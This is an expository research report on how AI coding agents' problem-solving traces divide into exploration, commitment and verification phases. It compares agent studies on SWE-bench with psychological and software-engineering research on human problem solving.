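# Exploration, commitment and verification in the problem-solving traces of AI agents

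## Agents, their traces and the two claims under test

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by taking actions and reading their results until it submits an answer. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, browse the web and do scientific work. Each run produces a trajectory, a record of what the model wrote, the actions it took and their results. Researchers now analyse thousands of trajectories, mostly from software repair, because a wrong answer alone does not show where the work went wrong.

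Two ideas recur in this research. The first is that agents work in phases, exploring the problem, then committing to one explanation of it or one plan, then verifying the result. The second is that agents typically fail because they never commit, and instead repeat similar steps without making progress.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only generates text. The software around it, which researchers call the scaffold (some papers say "framework" or "harness"), lets it act. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes its reasoning and then a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes more reasoning and another request. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research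 group Epoch AI documents its tests of coding models, describes such a loop. After each round, Epoch AI's scaffold adds a reminder of how many tokens (pieces of words) remain in the model's budget, and it forces a submission if the model exceeds that budget.

A step is one round of reasoning, action and result. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) represents a trajectory of *n* steps as an ordered list of *n* triples $(t_i, a_i, r_i)$, where $t_i$ is the model's stated thought at step *i*, $a_i$ the action and $r_i$ the result. Scaffolds usually cap the number of steps. In the study, the cap is 40 for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands.

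Here is an invented trajectory. A user has reported that a program's export function loses rows at the end of long tables.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the export code. | Search the project for "export_csv" | One match, in export.py |
| 2 | Rows go out in batches of 100. Nothing seems to write the last, partial batch. | Read export.py | The function's code |
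| 3 | Check this on a small case. | Run a script that exports 250 rows | The file holds 200 rows |
| 4 | Write the leftover rows after the loop ends. | Edit export.py | File saved |
| 5 | See whether that helped. | Run the script again | The file holds 250 rows |
| 6 | Make sure nothing else broke. | Run the project's tests | 41 pass, 1 fails: an empty table now produces a blank line |
| 7 | Write the leftovers only if there are any. | Edit export.py | File saved |
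| 8 | Check again. | Run the project's tests | 42 pass |

The agent then submits the changed code.

Most readers would call steps 1 to 3 exploration and steps 5, 6 and 8 verification. Commitment is harder to place. It is visible in the edit at step 4, but the agent already names the cause in its reasoning at step 2, so step 3 may be a test of an idea it had settled on. At step 7 the agent changes the repair but keeps the diagnosis. If it had instead discarded its edit and switched back and forth between this function and another, the run would have begun to look like the failures that the second idea describes.

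### What the scaffold contributes

Some scaffolds are small, such as mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python according to the SWE-bench website. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, come with their own tools for reading and editing files. The choice of scaffold changes what a trajectory looks like. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the actions in 143,209 trajectories from 117 models. They found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a built-in editing tool under a generic scaffold and 92.4% under Claude Code. In a comparison of raw commands, these would look like two different ways of working, so researchers first translate commands into general categories such as searching, editing and testing.

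The scaffold also supplies instructions, which often prescribe an order of work. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) quote two widely used sets. SWE-agent's instructions are to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the error, edit the source, run tests and think about edge cases. The OpenHands instructions add more steps, including one in which the model must state the problem and how to fix it before editing. An agent that explores, commits and verifies in that order may just be following its instructions.

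The model still seems to matter more than the scaffold. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combined 8 scaffolds with 14 models. The newest models were from about 2025. Two agents with the same model both solved or both failed a task far more often than two agents with the same scaffold. Prompts shaped the agents' tactics, but less with stronger models.

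### SWE-bench Verified

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which automatically scores agents on 500 real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the scoring. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, but never sees the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. A run counts as resolved only if every test passes.

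"Verified" means that software developers screened the tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per task, and dropped 68.3%, mainly because the report was too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. The 500 tasks in the final benchmark tend to be small. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) accordingly describes the benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

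When the benchmark appeared in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks with the best scaffold tried. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the scaffold mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex and 76.2% with Factory. The range was wider in 2024, when GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the scaffold.

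These scores overstate what the models can do because the models seem to have seen some of the tasks in training, which also affects the study of trajectories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (82), mostly tests that require a detail the bug report never mentions, and judged these tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, perhaps because newer models are better at guessing unstated requirements. However, OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks,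 which suggests that those tasks were in the training data. In one case, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the bug report did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was in a later version of the software.

An agent that partly remembers a repair has less to explore, so its trajectory may look more decisive than it would on an unfamiliar bug. Because of the faulty tests, some runs marked as failed contain a correct repair. The newest models hardly ever fail on this benchmark, so the large studies of failure on it rely on older models. Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection is more useful here because, on 416 of the 500 tasks, some of their 19 agents succeeded and others failed.

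Replacing the benchmark has proved difficult. OpenAI first recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. By OpenAI's count, the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding about 30% of those tasks broken. Badertdinov and Golubev used SWE-rebench, which draws on recent activity in software projects, in their case from January 2025 to May 2026. Using recent activity reduces but does not remove the risk that a model has seen the answer.

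### Scoring the outcome and studying the process

A benchmark score is an outcome evaluation, which depends only on the final state of the code. A process evaluation examines the trajectory. The two can give different results because an agent can take ten wrong turns, undo them all and submit the same repair as an agent that went straight to it.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The models Devstral-Small and DeepSeek-V3 both resolved it under SWE-agent with nearly identical repairs. Devstral-Small took 15 steps. It wrote a test to reproduce the bug, edited the file in several places, repeated a failed edit twice, edited again and ran its test before submitting. DeepSeek-V3 took 9 steps and submitted a single edit without running any test. It is hard to say which run was better, because Devstral-Small wasted effort but checked its repair.

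Larger samples confirm that passing runs vary widely. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs by eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, on how closely each resembled other successful runs at the same task and how orderly it was. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working repair in a disorderly way, such as by retrying blindly or skipping checks. That percentage depends on the cut-off. The differences between models, whose rates ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%, are harder to attribute to the cut-off because it was the same for all eight.

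Newer models differ just as much. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of test runs. The agents in each pair shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three measures. When they compared two halves of one agent's runs, the halves differed this way less than 1% of the time, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the result. On one task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and Sol 11.6.

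That last contrast is partly due to counting exploration in steps. Opus 5 made many narrow searches, while Sol in one run read 800 lines of a file with a single command. The step count measures how often an agent looked, and two agents can read the same amount of code in very different numbers of steps.

Runs of nearly equal length can also end differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two SWE-agent runs on another Django bug, one with Claude 4 Sonnet that took 37 actions and one with GPT-4 that took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

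### The two claims

The phase claim is that trajectories divide into identifiable stretches of exploration (gathering information about the problem), commitment (settling on one explanation or plan that later steps act on) and verification (checking whether the attempted solution works). The claim fails if these activities alternate from one step to the next, or if people who label the same trajectory cannot agree on where one phase ends. It is also much less interesting if agents follow this order only because the scaffold instructs them to.

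Some agents verify too little for a verification phase to show in their traces. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) classifies the steps in 347 runs of an agent system named DunCrew and reports that 46.6% explored, 37.5% executed changes and only 3.3% verified.

The missing-commitment claim holds that failing runs typically fail because the agent never settles. Either it loops, repeating actions without progress, or it thrashes, repeatedly changing its work without keeping the changes. *Your Agent Has a Genome* reports that runs with three exploratory steps in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time, slightly above average for that system. It concludes that long exploration does no harm and that trouble comes from "the failure to transition from exploration to execution". The success rate supports the first conclusion, but the second is an interpretation, since an agent may also fail to move on because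 the task is too hard for it. Bouzenia and Pradel, who read 120 trajectories closely, also found cycles in failed runs where the agent repeated actions without adapting.

Agents may instead fail by settling too early. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, points out that a wrong early choice can steer every later action and lead the agent to a coherent but incorrect result. Such a run does not lack commitment. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data contain failures that look similar. Twelve tasks needed only a small change to a single file, yet all 19 agents failed them. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. Given the findings of OpenAI's audit, faulty tests may explain some of those failures, but they are not cases of an agent failing to act.

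GPT-4's 28 syntax errors are harder to classify. The agent had chosen its file and stuck to it, but it may have lacked the ability to write a valid edit. An agent can appear to thrash because it has no plan or because it cannot carry one out, and the missing-commitment claim is true only in the first case.

### Three statistics

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It ranges from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relation. For example, it can show whether the agents that explore the most also solve the most problems.

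*Kappa* measures how far people who label the same material agree beyond what chance would produce. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Sahoo and colleagues obtained 0.933 from seven people who labelled 200 steps by phase, which is very high.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a failed run, above a randomly chosen negative one, such as a resolved run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Mehta's monitor uses a model's internal activity in three partial runs to predict how much whole runs at a task would vary, with an average AUROC of 0.81. It predicts whether the agent has settled into stable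 behaviour, which Mehta states can be wrong.

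## Phases and commitment in studies of human problem solving

The idea that problem solving has phases is about a century old and was first applied to people. Psychologists and mathematicians proposed lists of stages, and later researchers compared such lists with recordings of people at work. A record of actions and remarks is not already divided into phases, which made the comparison difficult then and causes the same difficulty with agents' trajectories now.

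### Stages and search

The best-known list of phases comes from *The Art of Thought* (1926), in which the English political scientist Graham Wallas divided creative thinking into four stages. In preparation, the thinker investigates the problem "in all directions". During incubation, they stop thinking about it consciously. The "happy idea" arrives in illumination, and verification comes last. According to *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026), these stages still circulate as a foundational model of creativity.

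The Marginalian (2013) notes that Wallas worked from his own observations and the accounts of famous inventors and polymaths. These are mostly memories of success, since people who prepared and incubated for years without an insight rarely wrote about it. We therefore can't learn from the list how failed attempts differ.

In his 1945 book *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya advised students to follow four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back. SWE-agent's instructions give a model similar kinds of advice. In his 1992 review chapter *Learning to think mathematically*, the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld objects that Pólya's strategies are too vague for anyone who doesn't already know them. One of them is to examine special cases. For a sum that depends on a whole number *n*, that means trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 and looking for a pattern. For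 a question about the roots of polynomials, the same approach can waste a lot of time, and the useful special cases are polynomials that factor easily. Schoenfeld estimates that this strategy covers a dozen or more distinct procedures. Labels such as "exploration" can also be too vague, since two solvers can both be exploring while only one of them is looking at anything useful.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), described problem solving as search, without a fixed series of stages. The solver looks for a sequence of operations that leads from a starting state to a goal, through a problem space made up of the problem's possible states. One of their puzzles was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The rightmost column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column adds L + L + 1, so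 R is odd. In the leftmost column, 5 plus G makes R, so R is 7 or 9. A solver who tries 9 first will run into trouble at the column O + E = O, which works only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E must be 9. Then R can't be 9, and the solver goes back and tries 7, which works.

Choosing 9 was a small commitment, and abandoning it was progress because only one option remained. An observer who counted reversals without following the arithmetic might have called this change thrashing.

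Newell and Simon also studied students working on problems in symbolic logic. Schoenfeld points out that they excluded anyone who knew what the symbols meant, because they wanted to write programs that would manipulate symbols without understanding them. Their account therefore fits puzzles with clear rules better than tasks like debugging, where much of the work is finding out what the problem is.

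### How Schoenfeld coded recordings

*Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) presented a way to analyse the "managerial" side of problem solving, meaning the decisions that shape how an attempt goes. Researchers have since applied Schoenfeld's categories to the written reasoning of language models.

Merrilyn Goos and Peter Galbraith used a version of the method with school students in 1996. Their paper, *Do It This Way! Metacognitive Strategies in Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving*, describes the method as filming two students, without interrupting them, while they talk and solve a problem together. Schoenfeld preferred pairs because partners have to explain and defend their decisions, so the recording captures more of their thinking, and because people feel less pressure when their partner is equally stuck.

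A coder then divides the transcript into episodes, each a stretch of time in which the students do one thing: read, analyse, explore, plan, implement or verify. The coder also marks points at which the students could make a decision. These include transitions between episodes, moments when someone notices new information or assesses a detail, and moments when the students should have reviewed their overall progress. Goos and Galbraith found the last kind hard to identify, as Schoenfeld had acknowledged. The coder has to judge that a review should have happened when it didn't.

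The result is a chart with six rows, one for each activity, and time along the bottom. For agents, this report counts reading, analysing and exploring all as exploration. Schoenfeld separates analysis from exploration because analysis stays close to the problem as stated, while exploration searches more widely for something that might help. Commitment appears as a move into implementation rather than as its own row, and the length of the implementation bar shows how long the students kept going.

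The method relies on judgement. Scott (1994), who used the same six categories, calls the division subjective but still useful for showing how solvers control their work. Recording pairs also changes what the researcher observes, because students influence each other and might have behaved differently alone.

One of Goos and Galbraith's transcripts shows why the coding is difficult. Two sixteen-year-olds, whom they call Rick and David, had to work out how fast a cricket fielder must run to catch a ball 1.3 metres above the ground. They read the problem carelessly, left the 1.3 metres off their diagram and started calculating at once. Rick used the ball's horizontal speed where he needed its vertical speed. David objected until Rick gave up the calculation, and they tried several other equations without success. Then David saw why the catching height mattered, reread the problem and drew a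 new diagram, and the two finally analysed the problem carefully.

The episodes up to that point were reading with a little analysis, then implementation, exploration, reading and analysis. Pólya recommended a different order, but the second reading was more useful than the first because the boys now knew what they had missed. They had committed too early, and recovered because one of them kept checking the other's work.

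### Students who never reconsidered

Most students in Schoenfeld's recordings did not recover in this way. He collected more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. Schoenfeld reports that in roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and pursued it "come hell or high water". If the direction was wrong, they were bound to fail. One pair kept to their first approach for the full twenty minutes, despite clear signs that it wasn't working. When asked how it would have helped solve the problem, they couldn't say.

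Schoenfeld contrasts the students with a mathematician who solved a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem and began to implement a solution only when he was sure of the direction. He kept commenting on his progress, saying for instance that he didn't know where to start or that he needed only one more technique to finish. He had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students, so greater knowledge does not explain the difference. He also had plenty of bad ideas but dropped them.

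The mathematician is a single case, which Schoenfeld presents as typical of experts. The 60% figure is based on more evidence, but it is one researcher's rough count, and it is a share of all attempts, not just failed ones. It also applies only to unfamiliar problems. With routine exercises, students can tell from the context which method to use, so they have little to reconsider. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks may be closer to such exercises for a strong model.

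The best evidence that reconsidering matters comes from Schoenfeld's problem-solving course. Students spent about a third of class time working in small groups while he walked around asking them what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they had no answers, but after most of a semester they habitually discussed the questions before he arrived. Schoenfeld found that after the course, students chose an approach quickly and never reconsidered it in fewer than 20% of attempts, and that they solved more problems.

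One pair recorded after the course began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption and dropped it within minutes. They then spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations before one of them said they were getting nowhere and should start again. They soon found a solution. This pair abandoned two plans, while the pair who stuck with their first idea for twenty minutes abandoned none. A measure that counted abandoned plans as a sign of trouble would wrongly rank this pair's attempt below the other.

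The course taught more than self-monitoring, so some of the improvement may have come from better strategies. Lester, Garofalo and Kroll gave two seventh-grade classes about 16 hours of similar instruction over 12 weeks. Goos and Galbraith describe the results as less positive than Schoenfeld's, partly because the younger students knew less mathematics. Solvers who monitor their work can notice that an approach is failing, but they still need another approach to try.

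Students can also give up too soon. Schoenfeld asked more than 200 high school students how long they would work on a problem before deciding it was impossible, and the average answer was 11.7 minutes. He argues that students who believe a problem is impossible after so little time abandon problems they could have solved. This evidence is weaker than the videotapes because it comes from questionnaire answers.

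### Commitment and habit

Schoenfeld's observations of students show what happens when people settle too early, but they don't explain why settling makes people less likely to reconsider. The German psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer offered an explanation in 1987 with their Rubicon model, named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war. In the model, a person first weighs possible goals by how desirable and achievable they are. The person crosses the Rubicon by forming an intention to pursue one of them, then plans when and how to act, acts, and evaluates the result.

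According to the model, people think differently before and after making a choice. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer interrupted volunteers before or after a choice and asked what they had been thinking about. Those who were still choosing thought more about the merits of the options, and those who had chosen thought more about how to proceed. In 1989 Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked people to judge how much control they had over a light that came on regardless of what they did. When the light came on often, people who had just been planning how to carry out a project overestimated their control more than people who had just been weighing a decision.

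This narrowing of attention is useful because someone who reopened the decision every few minutes would never finish anything. That is roughly the problem with failing agents, according to the missing-commitment claim. But people who have stopped asking whether their goal is right may overlook evidence that it isn't. Applying the Rubicon model to debugging is an analogy, because the model is about choosing goals, and a programmer with a bug report already has a goal and is choosing between explanations of the bug.

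People can also get stuck without making any deliberate choice. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments on what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. His volunteers had three jars of known size and had to measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

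$$127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100$$

After several problems with this solution, the jars held 23, 49 and 3 units and the target was 20. The practised method still works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, whereas people without the practice nearly always found the short one. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method gives 42, and only the short method works. Many of the practised volunteers failed to solve this problem.

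Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found a related effect in strong chess players in 2008. The players saw a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the familiar solution, they said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at squares from the solution they already had. People's reports of their own search can therefore be wrong even when they are sincere. The same may be true when an agent writes that it is considering alternatives, so it helps to check which files the agent opens next.

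### Finding stages in brain scans

Coders who look for six kinds of episode tend to find those six. John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem by using a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, to look for stages in brain scans.

Such a model assumes that a person passes through a series of states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state tends to produce its own pattern of brain activity. *A statistical approach for segregating cognitive task stages from multivariate fMRI BOLD* specifies the model by three components: the probability $\pi_i$ of starting in state *i*, the probability $a_{ij}$ of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and a distribution $f(v \mid i)$ of the activity patterns *v* that state *i* produces. The joint probability of a sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and a series of scans $v_1, \dots, v_T$ is then

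$$\pi_{s_1} f(v_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} a_{s_{t-1}s_t}\, f(v_t \mid s_t)$$

A computer estimates the three components from the scans and finds the most probable sequence of states. Nobody has to mark where a stage begins, so the method suits tasks that people do at their own pace. Anderson's group uses a variant, the hidden semi-Markov model, that also estimates how long each stage lasts. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the shortest possible stay in a state is always the most probable, which is unrealistic for a stage such as planning.

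In *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation* (2016), Anderson, Aryn Pyke and Jon Fincham applied the method to people solving arithmetic problems and found four stages, which they named encoding, planning, solving and responding. They then tested whether the names were right. The planning stage was longer when the method of solution was less obvious, the solving stage when the problem needed more calculations, and the responding stage when the answer was harder to enter. Because these three stages lengthened for different reasons, the results suggest that they are not just an arbitrary division of the time.

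*Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states* applies the method to an experiment in which people studied a new arithmetic rule and then used it. The experimenters had recorded when each of five parts of the task began and ended, so researchers can compare the inferred states with the known boundaries.

This is good evidence that people go through real stages, at least on short problems. But Anderson's model assumes that the stages come in a fixed order, so it can't show whether people follow that order or how often they go back. The participants had also already learned how to solve this kind of problem, so they had little opportunity to pick a wrong approach and stick with it, which matters most in Schoenfeld's recordings.

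### Software developers at work

Programmers' work is closer to what coding agents do, and its stages are less orderly. In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) gave ten experienced developers 70 minutes to fix bugs in an unfamiliar drawing program of about 500 lines and add features to it. The researchers logged 2,870 actions from video. The developers roughly began by searching for relevant code, then worked out how its parts were connected, and then edited it. They repeated parts of this sequence when searches failed or edits introduced new errors. The researchers left testing out of their charts of the sequence because it seemed to occur throughout, so the charts can't show whether the developers had a verification phase.

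On average, 88% of a developer's searches led to nothing the developer later used, and the developer spent about 25 minutes of the session on irrelevant code. In one task, where the program's canvas was only partly painted after the window changed size, developers searched for methods with "paint" in the name and arrived at one that had nothing to do with the bug. They also returned to a place they had recently left in 27% of their moves along direct links in the code, such as from a variable to its declaration. Even so, they completed 3.4 of the five tasks on average, so a rule that treated every return or fruitless search as a sign of failure would often flag competent people.

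*An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) identifies 89 debugging episodes in 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers. An episode runs from the first sign of a bug until the developer fixes it or stops trying. The two researchers coded a sample separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.75 for the episodes and 0.84 for the activities within them, such as browsing and editing files or testing the program.

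Browsing was most common in the first half of episodes and editing in the middle. Testing peaked at the beginning, perhaps because developers wanted to see the bug for themselves, and again at the end. When many episodes are combined, this pattern resembles phases of exploration, change and verification, but all three activities also occurred outside these periods. After an edit, the developers' next activity was a test 58% of the time, and after a test it was another edit 56% of the time. A single episode may therefore look more like a cycle of editing and testing.

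Alaboudi and LaToza also compared the shortest quarter of episodes, which took under a minute, with the longest quarter, which took at least 12.3 minutes. Developers made their first edit after 6 seconds on average in the short episodes and after 3.2 minutes in the long ones. The short episodes probably involved easy bugs that the developer had only just introduced, for which an immediate edit is sensible, so the difference doesn't mean that exploring made the work slow.

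These observations are the main objection to dividing problem solving into stages. Wallas himself accepted that his stages overlap in everyday thinking. Schoenfeld also describes a 1979 study by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, in which people planned a day of errands around a town. A detail they noticed along the way often led them to revise or replace the general plan, rather than the plan determining the details. On this view, the question of where planning ends and execution begins may have no good answer, because a person learns what the plan should be partly by trying to carry it out.

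In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004) asked five developers to make the same change to a text editor of about 65,000 lines. The successful developers learned how the relevant parts were structured, wrote a detailed plan and then carried it out mostly in order, in little more than half the time allowed. The unsuccessful ones skimmed the code and guessed. Their behaviour is the closest example of a failure of commitment in these studies, but with only five participants it is hard to separate the effects of method and skill. The experimenters required everyone to spend the first hour investigating the code without changing it, so the exploration phase was part of the study's design.

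### What the human evidence predicts

If agents fail as people do, their failed trajectories should be of at least two kinds. In one, the agent skims, guesses and moves on without pursuing any explanation far enough to test it. In another, it chooses an explanation early and works on it steadily to the end. The evidence from people is much stronger for the second kind, since it rests on more than a hundred recordings, and it counts against the claim that failing agents typically never commit.

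The amount of exploration alone should then be a poor guide to how well an agent is solving a problem. An agent may explore a lot because it is analysing carefully or searching aimlessly, and explore little because it is rushing or the bug is easy. Its behaviour after a test fails or an output contradicts its explanation is more informative. Successful solvers should change course more often than unsuccessful ones at these points, and less often when the evidence supports their approach. To test this, researchers need to know what the agent believed, what it then observed and what it did next, which counts of searches, edits and tests don't show.

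In Alaboudi and LaToza's recordings, half of the attempts to fix a bug from a project's issue tracker ended without a fix, because the developer needed more information or put the bug off. Benchmarks rarely give agents either option, which limits the comparison with people. An agent usually has to submit something or run out of steps, so some of the looping in failed trajectories may happen because the agent has no useful way to stop.

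## What counts as a phase in an agent's trace

Schoenfeld's coders read each transcript and judged where one episode ended and the next began. Researchers with thousands of agent runs can't work that way, so they write rules that a computer applies to every action. The phases they find depend partly on those rules.

### Three meanings of the word

In this research, a phase can be a category of action, so that reading a file counts as exploration wherever it happens in the run. A phase can also be a block, an unbroken series of actions in one category. A third option is a hidden state, which the analyst infers from the pattern of actions or from the model's internal activity, much as Anderson's group inferred stages from brain scans.

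The same run can be divided differently under each of the three meanings. Suppose an agent alternates between one edit and one test for twenty steps. Half of the run is verification if phases are categories, but the run has twenty phases of one step each if they are blocks. A hidden Markov model might assign every step to a single state that produces edits and tests equally often, which an analyst could call "repair".

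The claim that agents work in phases is about blocks of steps or hidden states, so the share of steps in each category can't support it. Shuffling the steps within each DunCrew run, for example, would not change the share of exploring steps.

A real phase should pass three tests:

- **Contiguity.** Steps of one kind come in longer blocks than a random shuffle of the same steps would give.
- **Order.** The blocks follow the expected sequence more often than the labelling rule alone would produce.
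- **Distinct function.** A block does a job of its own, so some change in the task or the instructions lengthens or shortens it while leaving the others mostly alone. Anderson, Pyke and Fincham's planning and solving stages passed this test.

### Labelling a run

The most detailed published procedure is Graphectory, by Liu and colleagues. They ran each of four models from 2024 and 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-Small and Claude Sonnet 4) with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 4,000 runs. They use three phases: finding the bug (localization, L), changing the code (patching, P) and checking the change (validation, V).

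Two of the researchers and the model GPT-5 first decided separately which phases each tool or command could serve. Where they disagreed, the two people settled the matter. Many tools turned out to serve several phases, so the algorithm needs context. It works as follows:

1. Split any combined command into its parts.
2. If an action can serve only one phase, give it that label.
3. Otherwise, find out whether the action concerns a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything.
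4. If the action creates or changes a source file, label it P. If it creates or changes a test file, label it L before the first patch and V afterwards.
5. If the action searches or reads (with commands such as `grep` or `cat`), label it V when it concerns a test file after the first patch, and L in all other cases.
6. If the action runs code or tests (`python` or `pytest`), label it L before the first patch and V afterwards.
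7. Label everything else "general" and leave it out of the sequence.

The algorithm then merges neighbouring actions with the same label and writes the length of each block as a subscript.

The two successful repairs of the Django bug django-10973, which appeared earlier as an example of different routes to the same result, show what this produces. Here is Devstral-Small's run:

| Steps | What the agent did | Label |
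|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Found the file client.py | L |
| 5 | Wrote a test to reproduce the bug | L |
| 6–10 | Edited client.py, with two failed edits at the end | P |
| 11 | Looked at client.py again | L |
| 12 | Edited a different part of it | P |
| 13 | Ran the test from step 5 | V |
| 14–15 | Submitted | general |

Devstral-Small's run becomes $L_5 P_5 L P V$. DeepSeek-V3 searched for six steps, edited once and submitted, so its run becomes $L_6 P$. Without the lengths, the sequences are LPLPV and LP. SWE-agent's instructions prescribe L, P and V in that order. Liu and colleagues allow an agent to return to an earlier phase, so Devstral-Small complied with the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did not comply because it never validated.

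The labels in Devstral-Small's run are somewhat more contiguous than chance would produce. The thirteen labels form five blocks, while a random shuffle would give about eight on average. But the validation phase is a single test run, and the agent wrote that test during steps the algorithm labeled as localization.

The sequence also has no letter for commitment, because Liu and colleagues label only actions. They leave out reasoning because, they say, some of it precedes every action and different pieces of it are hard to tell apart. The first P marks when the agent began to change the code. The agent may have settled on an explanation well before then, or may not have had one yet.

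### Two other sets of labels

Mehtiyev and Assunção use 13 symbols and account for the result of each action. Three symbols cover locating code by browsing a whole file, reading a chosen part or searching. Four cover edits, which can be clean, cause a syntax error, cause an import error, or return to a file the agent has already changed. Four cover validation: a passed test, a failed test, a runtime error, and running a script that reproduces the bug. The last two cover environment setup and everything else.

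The results matter because two runs can have similar phases but end differently. On a bug in the astronomy library astropy, Kimi K2 in the scaffold CodeSweep and GPT-4 in SWE-agent both took 32 steps. GPT-4 edited at once, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end. Kimi K2 read the code first, then made a series of failed repairs before it reached a passing test. Written only as P and V, the long middle stretches of the two runs would look much alike.

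The two schemes also classify bug reproduction differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção count running a reproduction script as validation at any point in the run, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as localization if it happens before the first edit. The invented run at the start of this report, in which an agent repaired an export function, would be $L_3 P V_2 P V$ under Graphectory. Under the 13 symbols, it would contain a validation step before the first edit, because the agent ran a script at step 3 to reproduce the bug.

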